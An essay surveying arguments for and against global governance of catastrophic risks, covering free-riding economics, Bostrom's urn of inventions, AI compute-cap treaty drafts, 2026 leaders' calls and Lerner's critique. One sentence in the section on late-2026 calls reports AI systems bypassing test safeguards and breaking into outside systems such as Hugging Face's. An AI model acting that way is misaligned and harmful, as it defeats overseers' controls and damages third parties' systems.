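# Arguments against global governance of catastrophic technological risks

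## Global governance and the risks it is meant to reduce

Global governance means the rules, bodies and norms through which people try to bind or steer conduct across all or most states. Many scientists, officials and writers see it as the proper answer to catastrophic risks, meaning the chance that an event such as a nuclear war, an engineered plague or an accident with advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation. They reason that because these dangers cross every border, the rules against them must too. The historian Michael Bess argues in *Planet in Peril* (2022) that only a "comprehensive system of global regulation" can reduce the danger from pandemics. In *The Challenges of the 21st Century* (2020), Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff find existing legal institutions largely inadequate and want a stronger capacity to enforce international law.

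Critics deny that a global danger by itself calls for a global rule. The fullest statement of their case is *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), by the law professor Craig Lerner. He attributes the inference to "little more than linguistic parallelism", since the word "global" describes both the problem and the solution.

### From voluntary codes to world government

"Governance" is a wider word than "government". It covers the laws that states make and enforce, but also the norms that companies, scientific societies and charities produce without a state behind them. The political scientist James Rosenau, whom Lerner quotes, applied the word to "systems of rule at all levels of human activity", including families. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, also include problem-solving between public and private bodies. Lerner complains that a word this broad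 hardly lets anyone say anything intelligent about it. His complaint is fair, and it also matters for judging his own case, because an objection to a world state may not apply to a laboratory safety code. It helps to sort the forms of governance by how much control states give up.

Voluntary codes are the loosest form of global governance. In 1975, biologists who worked with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) met at Asilomar, California, and drafted guidelines for their own experiments. Treaties go further because member states accept obligations to one another. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some treaties also rely on a standing body with inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends staff into nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting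 uranium or plutonium into bombs.

The most centralized form of global governance would be a world government, a single authority above states with the power to make and enforce law. Nobody has ever set one up, so the only examples are proposals. In a 1947 open letter to the United Nations General Assembly, Albert Einstein proposed that voters across the world elect the Assembly directly and that the Security Council answer to it. He hoped that a world government would eventually follow, but the members adopted none of his proposals. More recently, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Nathan and Hyams cite, has argued that unknown threats from new technologies give a strong reason for world government, together with unprecedented surveillance of individual citizens.

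States give up varying degrees of sovereignty along this range, meaning their final authority over what happens on their territory. A government that ratifies a treaty uses that authority to restrict itself on one subject, usually with a right to withdraw, which is far less than handing the authority over. Lawyers draw a related distinction between hard law, which is binding and enforceable, and soft law, which consists of codes, guidelines and standards that people can ignore without breaking the law. No police force enforces hard law between states, so other states have to punish violations, for instance by refusing to trade. Soft law can also lead to binding rules over time. Governments first dealt with ozone depletion through soft instruments and adopted binding ones later. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Kenneth Abbott, whom Lerner cites, think that voluntary programmes on nanotechnology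 could help prepare for legislation in the same way.

### How separate efforts add up

The economic argument for common rules begins with externalities, the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people who had no part in it. Nathan and Hyams describe a line of work that treats dangerous research in these terms. A laboratory that finds out how to synthesise a highly infectious pathogen gets the publication and the grants, while everyone else bears part of the risk that somebody misuses the method. A country that pays to prevent a catastrophe, by contrast, also protects other countries, which tempts them to free-ride by enjoying that safety without paying for it.

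The economist Scott Barrett (1999) compares such situations to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Players who meet only once, with no authority above them, fail to produce the collective good. States, however, deal with one another repeatedly, which gives them more opportunity to make promises and to retaliate, so the game does not show whether they need a common authority.

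The damage free-riding does depends on how individual contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described other possibilities, including that the smallest or the largest contribution alone determines what a community gets. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the same division to global dangers. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates it with a city under attack. The city's protection may depend on the strength of one wall, which reflects the sum of the builders' efforts. It may depend on the wall's height at its lowest point, which reflects the smallest effort, or on the highest of several walls, which reflects the largest.

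In what economists call a best-shot problem, the outcome depends on the largest single effort, so one success is enough for everybody. When a house catches fire, for example, only one neighbour has to phone the fire brigade. Barrett opens *Why Cooperate?* with a version of the catastrophic example, an asteroid on course for Earth. The Japan Times' *Main challenge is how to price carbon* (2007) puts the chance of collision at 10 per cent in ten years and concludes that governments would spend whatever it took to divert the object. Barrett argues that a capable country has reason to act alone because it stands to lose more from the impact than the diversion would cost. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, adds that leaders would still rather have another country that could afford it pay.

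Whether a country will pay for a mission alone also depends on how much it expects to lose. Suppose a mission costs $10 billion. A country that expects to lose $100 billion will pay for it even if nobody else does. If a hundred countries each expect to lose $5 billion, none will pay for it alone, although together they stand to lose fifty times the price. Smaller asteroids are closer to the second case, because only some countries would suffer badly. Lerner calculates that Germany covers about 0.07 per cent of the Earth's surface, so it has little reason to fear a direct hit.

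In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the worst performer. For example, if each family on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in wherever a family has neglected its stretch. Preventing the escape of an engineered pathogen is also a weakest-link problem, because one careless laboratory can undo the caution of all the others. Barrett's own example is polio eradication, which requires every country to take part.

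In an aggregate-effort problem, the outcome depends only on the total of everyone's efforts. Flatmates who split an electricity bill face a small version of this problem, because whoever switches off the heater bears all of the discomfort but gets only a fraction of the saving. Greenhouse-gas emissions are the catastrophic version. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, so efforts to limit warming can succeed without them, though not without the largest emitters.

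Hirshleifer concluded that free-riding is least common in weakest-link problems, where a single failure harms everyone, and most common in best-shot problems. A family that neglects its stretch of sea wall floods its own house, and it knows that nobody else's work will make up for the neglect. In a best-shot problem, by contrast, each party can hope that another will act first. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction by having people contribute in turn under all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed it.

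That gives some support to people who doubt the need for global rules, but less than it first appears. Varian works out what happens when the parties differ. Each has a level of effort beyond which it does not consider more safety worthwhile, and in a weakest-link problem the result cannot rise above the lowest of these levels. If nine states would each spend 100 on securing their laboratories and a tenth would spend only 10, all ten get the protection that 10 buys, and the nine have no reason to spend more. They may all spend even less, since a state that expects neglect elsewhere gains nothing from its own care. Varian also shows that when costs vary between parties, each added party tends to make the system less reliable, because it raises the odds that one of them finds safety very expensive. This matters for global governance because there are nearly two hundred states. In such cases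 the problem is more indifference, poverty or mistrust than free-riding, and aid to the weakest member may do more good than a penalty. For this reason, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states is a collective good in itself.

The sea wall and the asteroid mission require people to build something, but reducing the risk from weapons and dangerous experiments often requires them to hold back, and Barrett gives "mutual restraint" its own chapter. Restraint resembles a weakest-link problem because the least restrained party sets the level of danger. However, that party may gain something, such as a military lead or a market, while a family that neglects the sea wall saves time but gains no power over its neighbours. The reassuring results of experiments on weakest-link games therefore do not carry over directly to an arms race.

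### Nuclear war, climate change and advanced AI

A nuclear war would start with a decision or a mistake by one of the nine governments that have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia own most of the warheads. The group is small enough for its leaders to meet in one room, but any one of them could start a nuclear war. Leaders who order an attack expose their own people to retaliation, so the countries that cause the danger also bear much of it. Countries with no part in the conflict would still suffer from fallout, the collapse of trade, and, if soot from burning cities darkened the sky, failed harvests.

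Climate change has no such moment of decision. Billions of people cause it by heating homes, growing food and moving goods, and much of the harm will fall on people who are not yet born. It also affects countries differently. Lerner cites an analysis in which Russia, Canada and even the United States would on balance grow more food under small to moderate warming, and he doubts that the residents of Yakutsk, a Siberian city where January averages −38°C, would accept taxes to prevent it. The analysis dates from 1994 and concerns agriculture, so it is weak evidence about a country's overall interest or the effects of severe warming. It does support the narrower point that countries have unequal stakes in a shared atmosphere. Many countries must act for emissions to fall far enough, though a fairly small group of large economies produces most of them.

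People disagree about how many actors could develop advanced AI. Lerner wrote in 2017 that individuals or small groups could run AI experiments at low cost and "under the radar", which would make policing hopeless. That claim is out of date for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers now train these systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford to compete. Lerner's worry applies better once a system has been trained, because copying it is cheap, and if the developer publishes it openly, many people can run and modify it.

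The profits and any military advantage from AI go mainly to the developer and its home country, while the victims of an attack or of a loss of control could live anywhere. AI is partly a weakest-link problem, because one developer's failure might harm everyone, and partly a best-shot problem, because one team could protect everyone by finding and sharing a method for keeping AI systems under control.

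### Three separate objections

Lerner's criticisms of global governance fall under three heads: states will not manage it, it would help less than its advocates claim, and it would cost more than they admit. A little algebra keeps these apart. Take some particular agreement. Let p be the chance that states conclude it and keep to it, B the harm it would then prevent, over and above what they would have prevented anyway, and C everything it would cost them, including lost liberty and lost discoveries as well as money. The expected gain is p × (B − C). The claim that governance is infeasible concerns p, the claim about overstated benefits concerns B, and the claim about understated costs concerns C. (The formula treats a failed agreement as harmless. In practice states that keep their word while others cheat may end up worse off than if nobody had signed.)

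Any one of these quantities can be unfavourable while the others are not. States might sign a treaty on diverting large asteroids that required little of them but achieved almost nothing, because a space power would have acted without it. A polio campaign in a country at war could have large potential benefits and a modest cost, and still fail because vaccinators cannot get through. A critic could accept that Bostrom's world government, if it ever came about, might prevent the disasters he has in mind, and still reject it because of the power it would hold over ordinary people. The objections can also conflict. If C is greater than B, a low p is desirable, so a critic who believes that global governance would be ruinous should welcome evidence that it is impossible.

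Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology in late 2019 and 2020, including officials of the United Nations, the European Commission and the British government, and found widespread doubt that existing governance of catastrophic risks works. Early in 2020, an official who led United Nations policy on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Advocates can take this general dissatisfaction as proof that the world needs stronger institutions, but critics can take it as an example of what such institutions deliver, so it does not show which objection is right.

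The three quantities are logically separate, but people drafting an agreement usually have to trade them against each other. Weaker wording attracts more signatures but prevents less harm. Inspectors make cheating harder, but they also add expense, risk exposing secrets and give reluctant governments a reason to stay out. A fair test therefore has to judge one design at a time. Someone who dismisses voluntary codes as too weak, inspection as unattainable and world government as tyrannical has objected to three different proposals and may not have refuted any of them.

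## The case for global governance

Advocates of global governance disagree about which kind the world needs, but most of them share an argument. Catastrophes spread across borders, so much of the harm from a dangerous activity falls on other countries, and the government that allows it will tolerate more risk than the world as a whole would accept. Stricter governments elsewhere cannot fix this alone, because one large state outside the rules can continue whatever the others have given up. They conclude that the rules must bind every state that could cause the disaster.

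Suppose a government expects to gain $1 billion from a line of research that carries $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. If only 5 per cent of that harm, or $500 million, would fall on its own citizens, the government can expect a net gain of $500 million from allowing the research, even though the expected net loss to the world is $9 billion.

This arithmetic applies less well to a danger that would kill everyone. A leader who took such a danger seriously would have reason to stop without a treaty, unless he believed somebody else would go ahead anyway. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superhuman AI for this reason, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. For extinction risks, then, the argument depends mostly on what outsiders would do.

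Politicians and officials in very different countries make this argument. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote in September 2026 that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks of AI cross borders, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In China, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) similarly argues for a system centred on the United Nations, because national rules struggle to constrain AI and no country can escape its effects.

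### From the atomic bomb to the urn of inventions

Albert Einstein called for a world government within months of the bombing of Hiroshima. In an interview that the Atlantic Monthly published in November 1945, he argued that the bomb had made the existing problem of war between sovereign states more urgent. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military forces to a world government, and the United States to give it the secret of the bomb. Since the Soviet Union did not have the bomb, he suggested that it write the first draft of the constitution, which might reduce its distrust. The government would control all military matters and would need only one other power, to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, because he thought such oppression led to war. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared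 another war more.

Einstein's 1947 letter to the United Nations also considered what to do if a state refused to join. If the Soviet Union stayed out, he wrote, the other countries should form a partial world government that covered at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas, and should keep membership open. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because he feared having a great power outside the rules. Four leading Soviet scientists replied that a world government would serve the expansion of Western capitalism. The American government's own scheme for international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, also failed.

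The American judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, made the case more dispassionately in *Catastrophe* (2004). He considered risks including asteroids, global warming, bioterrorism and particle accelerator accidents, and asked how much people should pay to reduce each one. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered low. At that figure, eliminating a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of extinction is worth $60 million a year, while eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $600,000. The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

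Posner proposed an international environmental protection agency to enforce limits on pollution, and a board to review experiments that might end in catastrophe. He also accepted more surveillance and some loss of civil liberties to stop bioterrorists. States would have kept their armies and given up only some control over their industries and laboratories, far less than Einstein had asked of them.

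Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. People have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to wisdom. People cannot see a ball's colour before they draw it, and they cannot put it back, because they cannot forget an invention at will.

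Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and costly plants can produce. Physicists did not know this when they first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If people had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, and states have no reliable way to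 solve their common problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He describes four ways in which a world like this could be vulnerable:

- **Easy nukes.** A weapon of mass destruction becomes so cheap and simple that a few malicious people are enough. If one person in a million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.
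- **Safe first strike.** Powerful states gain the means to devastate the world and a reason to use them. If a surprise attack could destroy an enemy's whole arsenal, each side would fear that waiting meant losing.
- **Worse global warming.** Very many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a planet whose climate reacts far more strongly to the same emissions.
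- **Surprising strangelets.** A technology carries a hidden danger that its inventors overlook. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could halt technological progress in general, though he thinks people could slow particular dangerous lines of work. Better education or mental health care could change some people's motives but would not remove every potential attacker. If such efforts succeeded with 99 per cent of the 8,000, 80 would remain.

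He therefore thinks easy nukes would require preventive policing so thorough that hardly anyone could carry out an attack. He sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Such police could not restrain their own government, however, so global governance would be needed if states had an incentive to strike first. It would also be needed to prevent ruinous pollution if each country gained by leaving the cuts to others. Global governance would have to support the policing too, since an attack could begin in a single country that failed to watch its population. The argument fits hidden dangers less well, because neither police nor treaties help until somebody suspects the problem.

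Bostrom's argument is conditional on the urn containing a black ball. He does not claim to know that it does, only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it doesn't. This is enough to justify studying the problem and preparing for it, but it is a weaker reason to build the institutions now, because their drawbacks would be certain and the black ball might never be drawn.

### A legal duty and a draft treaty

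Bostrom wrote largely about technologies that nobody had invented. More recent advocates apply similar reasoning to AI, which companies are already building.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty, without any new treaty, to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that where harm may be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay. The right to life, in human rights law, requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They find that existing AI law does not fulfil this duty. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses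 of AI but does not address the risk of extinction, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI.

Each government would carry out this duty by regulating the developers on its own territory, so it would hand no authority to anyone else and would lose only the option of doing nothing. The argument is weakest on the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope and meaning, and the United States has long treated precaution as an approach rather than a binding rule. Even a court that accepted the duty would have to decide how much regulation was enough.

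Treaty drafts set out specific limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gave more detail in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers can do so safely, which they think could take decades.

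Their main limit is on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The ceiling is strict, since by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. People could go on using existing systems, but owners of AI chips would have to keep any large group of them in a monitored facility. A group would count as large if it exceeded the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

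A cap on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with less than 10²² FLOP, which is too little to be monitored. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, although they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

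The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Members would respond to a state that broke the rules with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. Scher and colleagues justify these powers with guesses about how quickly other developers would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, by their guess. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

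Members would give up a great deal of sovereignty. They would have to admit inspectors to their data centres and bar their own scientists from some work, and the United States would also lose its technological lead. States that refused to join would still face export controls and perhaps have their projects disrupted, so the agreement would restrict them without their consent.

Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses humans at all tasks. These answers are opinions about something that has never happened, but they make it hard to treat the danger as negligible. In the formula p × (B −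 C), the proposal relies on a very large B. Scher and colleagues concede that p is low for now because the political will does not exist.

### The calls of late 2026

Political leaders have asked for much less. In September 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and others signed an open letter calling for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact them. A year later, serving heads of government made their own appeal. By then, AI systems had bypassed the safeguards in their tests and broken into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

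The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

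The call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds open, as Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its signatories have therefore given up no sovereignty, although a body with real powers of verification would require them to give up some. A bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, as The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). By the advocates' own standard, rules must bind every state that could cause the disaster, and an appeal without the two leading AI powers does not meet it.

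The opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, in The Indian Express, supports a global regime but argues that one without China would become a Western club and prompt China to build a rival bloc. Its author, a defence and technology adviser, would leave most regulation to national law, add a duty to report incidents across borders, and limit inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency to the most capable systems. At the UN Security Council that September, however, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI.

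In November, France took a different route by involving companies as well as governments. Six countries and ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut systems down when things go wrong. The agreement limits developers without requiring states to give anything up. Nobody has explained who would enforce the promises, and Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

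Those who support global oversight in principle can still disagree about which institution should provide it. On 25 November a United Nations committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The aim was modest, but the vote was 79 to 57 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The European Union and the United States both objected, although the president of the European Commission had signed the September call. China has proposed a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation.

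### How far the advocates would go

Of these advocates, only Einstein wanted a world government, with powers limited almost entirely to military affairs. Bostrom wants states to be able to solve certain problems together reliably, which might or might not require a single authority above them. Scher and colleagues would leave every government in place and have two of them direct the halt. The leaders who signed the September call have committed only to exploring an institution.

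The case for global governance does not require believing that catastrophe is likely. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn about extinction from AI do not claim that the probability is high. Advocates also do not want global bans on every risky invention. Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they believe that people could not recover from a mistake.

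The argument requires only the states that could cause the disaster to take part. For a pathogen that any competent laboratory could make, that would be nearly every country. For frontier AI, it is only a few countries now, but there will be more if training becomes cheaper.

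## Craig Lerner's Tower of Babel argument

Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, begins his case against advocates of global governance with the biblical story of the Tower of Babel, in which people act together and God stops them. Many of these advocates hope that a common danger will persuade states to act together.

### The tower as a safety project

In the Book of Genesis, God tells the survivors of the Flood to spread across the earth. Their descendants, who all speak one language, settle on a single plain instead. They learn to bake bricks and start to build a tower that will reach heaven, hoping to make a name for themselves and stay together. God comes down to look, says that nothing they imagine will now be beyond them, and confuses their speech. They can no longer understand one another, so they abandon the tower and scatter.

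Lerner thinks the builders mainly wanted protection from another catastrophe like the Flood, which would make them forerunners of people who propose a joint defence against asteroids or pandemics. In Genesis, the builders mention only wanting fame and wanting to stay together, so his reading depends partly on later writers. In the version by the first-century Jewish historian Josephus, King Nimrod leads the builders, promises revenge on God for destroying their ancestors, and becomes a tyrant.

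Genesis leaves open whether the builders could have succeeded. God has to come down to see the tower, which suggests it was still far from heaven, but his remark suggests they might have reached it. Early commentators had no doubt that God was right to stop them. St Jerome wrote that God scattered the builders for their own good. Modern readers have more sympathy with the builders. Lerner connects this with the rise of science, since Francis Bacon and René Descartes wanted people to use knowledge of nature to escape disease and prolong life. Lerner leans towards the older view that humanity gained from its division.

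Lerner finds partial support in Immanuel Kant. In a 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history, Kant wrote that Scripture was right to portray the merging of peoples into one society, free from all external danger, as an obstacle to culture. He reasoned that rulers who expect a war need money, that a country grows rich through commerce, and that commerce requires some liberty, so the threat of war forces rulers to leave their subjects some freedom. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* describes an example from the same essay. While farmers and herdsmen threatened each other, rulers depended on their people and could not become complete despots. Once the herdsmen had moved into the cities, the danger of war faded and liberty ended.

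Lerner acknowledges that Kant agreed with the biblical story only for the time being. Kant thought that lasting peace would benefit people once they had perfected their culture, and he expected history to lead eventually to some form of international government. But according to VoegelinView, he worried that even then a world without conflict might lose its vitality. His argument supports separate states less strongly now than it did in 1786, when no war could have ended civilisation. The threat of war may discipline rulers, but a nuclear war would kill most of the people who benefit from that discipline.

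### Why scientists favour global solutions

In letters about war exchanged with Sigmund Freud in 1931 and 1932, Albert Einstein described himself as immune from nationalist bias and wrote that security required every nation to surrender part of its sovereignty unconditionally. Lerner considers this outlook typical of scientists and attributes it to their work. Atoms and numbers are the same in every country, and researchers make friends abroad, so borders come to seem arbitrary to them. When they discover a global danger, they almost automatically turn to a global solution. The public then listens to them because of their scientific achievements, although the choice of political institutions lies outside their expertise.

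One of Lerner's examples is a 2005 newspaper article in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy criticised the American government for publishing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. They wanted scientific organisations to reach international agreements limiting such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Lerner considers these requests hard to reconcile, since the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was a national effort. The requests conflict less than he suggests, because keeping dangerous information secret is a weakest-link problem, in which one publisher can undo everybody else's caution, while finding a defence is a best-shot problem, which one country could solve for all.

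Lerner's diagnosis explains why scientists might believe in global governance, but a belief with a suspicious origin can still be true. He also notes exceptions, such as the physicist Edward Teller, who worked on American weapons for decades. More seriously, he later gives a reason for common rules that has nothing to do with the word "global". Countries that fail to regulate science or emissions impose risks on other countries, and he calls this case for centralisation "clear". His charge that advocates rely on little more than a verbal parallel is therefore unfair by his own account, and he has to answer the argument about externalities.

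### The six objections

Lerner starts with infeasibility, which concerns p, the chance that states conclude an agreement and keep to it. He argues that countries have unequal reasons to act against a danger such as climate change, which would hurt some much more than others. A nearby supernova or the eruption of a volcano the size of Nevada would threaten everybody, but nobody can prevent either, so there is nothing to agree on. Dangerous research could in theory unite humanity, because it might threaten everyone and people could control it. But some countries expect profits or military advantages from it and will not want to give them up. Even if they agreed to, inspectors would struggle to find small, cheap experiments.

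This survey leaves out a case Lerner describes elsewhere. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide would probably kill everyone, and he imagines a space programme diverting one. He also mentions in a footnote that governments moved from voluntary to binding rules on ozone, but never considers what this implies for his claim that states are unlikely to agree.

The groupthink objection is that a common institution would judge badly even if states managed to build one. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in the early 1970s to describe how members of a group adjust their opinions to what they take to be the consensus. Lerner cites the fears of global cooling in the 1970s and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1984 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of nuclear war, at three minutes to midnight. In 1991 it moved the clock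 back to 17 minutes, and the Soviet Union dissolved soon afterward. A CIA analyst had listed the country's weaknesses in a 1983 memo, but few people shared his view.

Experts also overlook real threats. Israel failed to foresee the 1973 attack even though enemy tanks were gathering at its borders, and before the 2001 attacks hardly any American analyst imagined that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. Lerner says that organisations reward people for telling their superiors what they want to hear, while dissenters annoy everyone and may have left by the time they turn out to be right. He concludes that a single institution might concentrate on a fashionable danger and neglect others. This supports the claim that advocates overstate the benefits of global governance (B).

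The examples are weaker than the general point. The Doomsday Clock measures danger, so the peaceful end of the Cold War does not show that the danger in 1984 was small. The intelligence failures happened inside national agencies, which suggests that groupthink affects institutions of every size. A global body would make groupthink worse only if it replaced the national agencies or led them to think alike.

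Lerner presents the benefits of decentralisation as the same argument "in a positive light". If countries follow different rules, people can compare the results, as Americans can when their states try different regulations. Lerner relies on the law professor John McGinnis, who adds that more experiments produce more data about which policies work. Research in one field may also solve a problem in another; an advance in nanotechnology, for example, might help limit climate change. A uniform global rule would stop many of these experiments and override local preferences, so the objection mostly concerns C, the costs that advocates understate. It also lowers B if the separate efforts would have succeeded anyway.

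Lerner cites *The Walking Dead*, a television series he admits is wildly unrealistic, in which survivors of a plague seek help from the American government's disease control agency and find it useless and dangerous. His comparison with American states is a more serious argument. But those states experiment under a federal government that can step in when one of them harms another, so the comparison does not clearly favour a world without central authority.

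Lerner answers the complaint that separate efforts waste money by defending redundancy. Engineers install spare systems so that one fault does not cause a disaster, and Theodore Roosevelt took twelve pairs of glasses on a military campaign for the same reason. Lerner offers short calculations of how much spare systems and rival teams improve the odds. He also describes how redundancy failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its booster rockets had several rubber seals, but freezing weather affected all of them in the same way, and the shuttle was destroyed. He infers that backups must come from groups with different cultures and assumptions, which a single global structure is less likely to provide.

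The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that national borders create the necessary differences. Lerner quotes a warning that designers from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs. If scientists share an outlook across borders, as he argues in his account of Einstein, teams in different countries may overlook the same problems.

His objection from political accountability belongs mainly under C. Voters can control a government only if everyone knows who may vote and what counts as a majority. The US Constitution of 1787 settled such details, including how to choose senators. Lerner argues that people who promote "democratic governance" instead talk vaguely about inclusive participation, a phrase he takes from a United Nations job advertisement for a climate adviser. This vagueness lets officials claim the support of a majority that has never voted for them.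 Some writers are more open about their impatience with voters. The political scientist Mark Beeson, for example, has argued that climate change calls for "good authoritarianism".

Lerner fears that a global elite convinced it was saving humanity might crush dissent with the help of modern technology. He warns against exaggerating this danger but thinks it belongs on the list of global catastrophic risks. He also argues that global bodies would achieve less than nation-states, because they are too large and too unaccountable to act decisively. As evidence of what accountable governments can do, he cites the Manhattan Project and NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, which then had a budget of $40 million a year. This objection supports democracies more than nation-states as such, since the governments of China and Russia do not face elections that could realistically remove them.

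Lerner's last objection concerns the competitive pursuit of glory, because he believes that people work hardest for themselves and their own group. Charles Darwin hurried to publish his theory of natural selection before Alfred Wallace could take the credit, and rivalry with the Soviet Union took Americans to the moon. Lerner's oldest example comes from the Greek historian Herodotus. When Persia threatened Greece, many cities understood the oracle at Delphi to be telling them to flee. Athens asked again, and its leader Themistocles interpreted the new answer as advice to prepare a navy. Lerner implies that a single Greek government might have chosen flight for everyone. However, he also credits Athens with organising the other Greeks against Persia, so the victory required an alliance as well as an independent city.

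Group loyalty lowers p by making states less willing to surrender sovereignty. It also raises C, because a common programme that weakened rivalry might lose discoveries. Lerner argues that Einstein could not escape such loyalty either, because he became so attached to Israel that the country offered him its presidency. Einstein had been a Zionist for decades by then. In 1921, ten years before he told Freud that he had no nationalist bias, he published an essay on how he became one. This strengthens the point about his self-knowledge, but it does not make his politics contradictory, because the world government he proposed in 1945 would have taken control of armies and left nations in existence.

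### Tensions within the article

No published reply that names Lerner's article has been found, but parts of the article conflict with one another, including on voluntary codes. In his objection from infeasibility, Lerner questions whether scientists everywhere would give up legal, pioneering experiments that could bring them money and fame, and he concludes that people could easily evade or ignore such codes. Sixteen pages later, he recommends that scientists working on AI adopt voluntary guidelines like the biologists' at Asilomar. He had earlier listed Asilomar as an example of global governance and described its guidelines as still influential.

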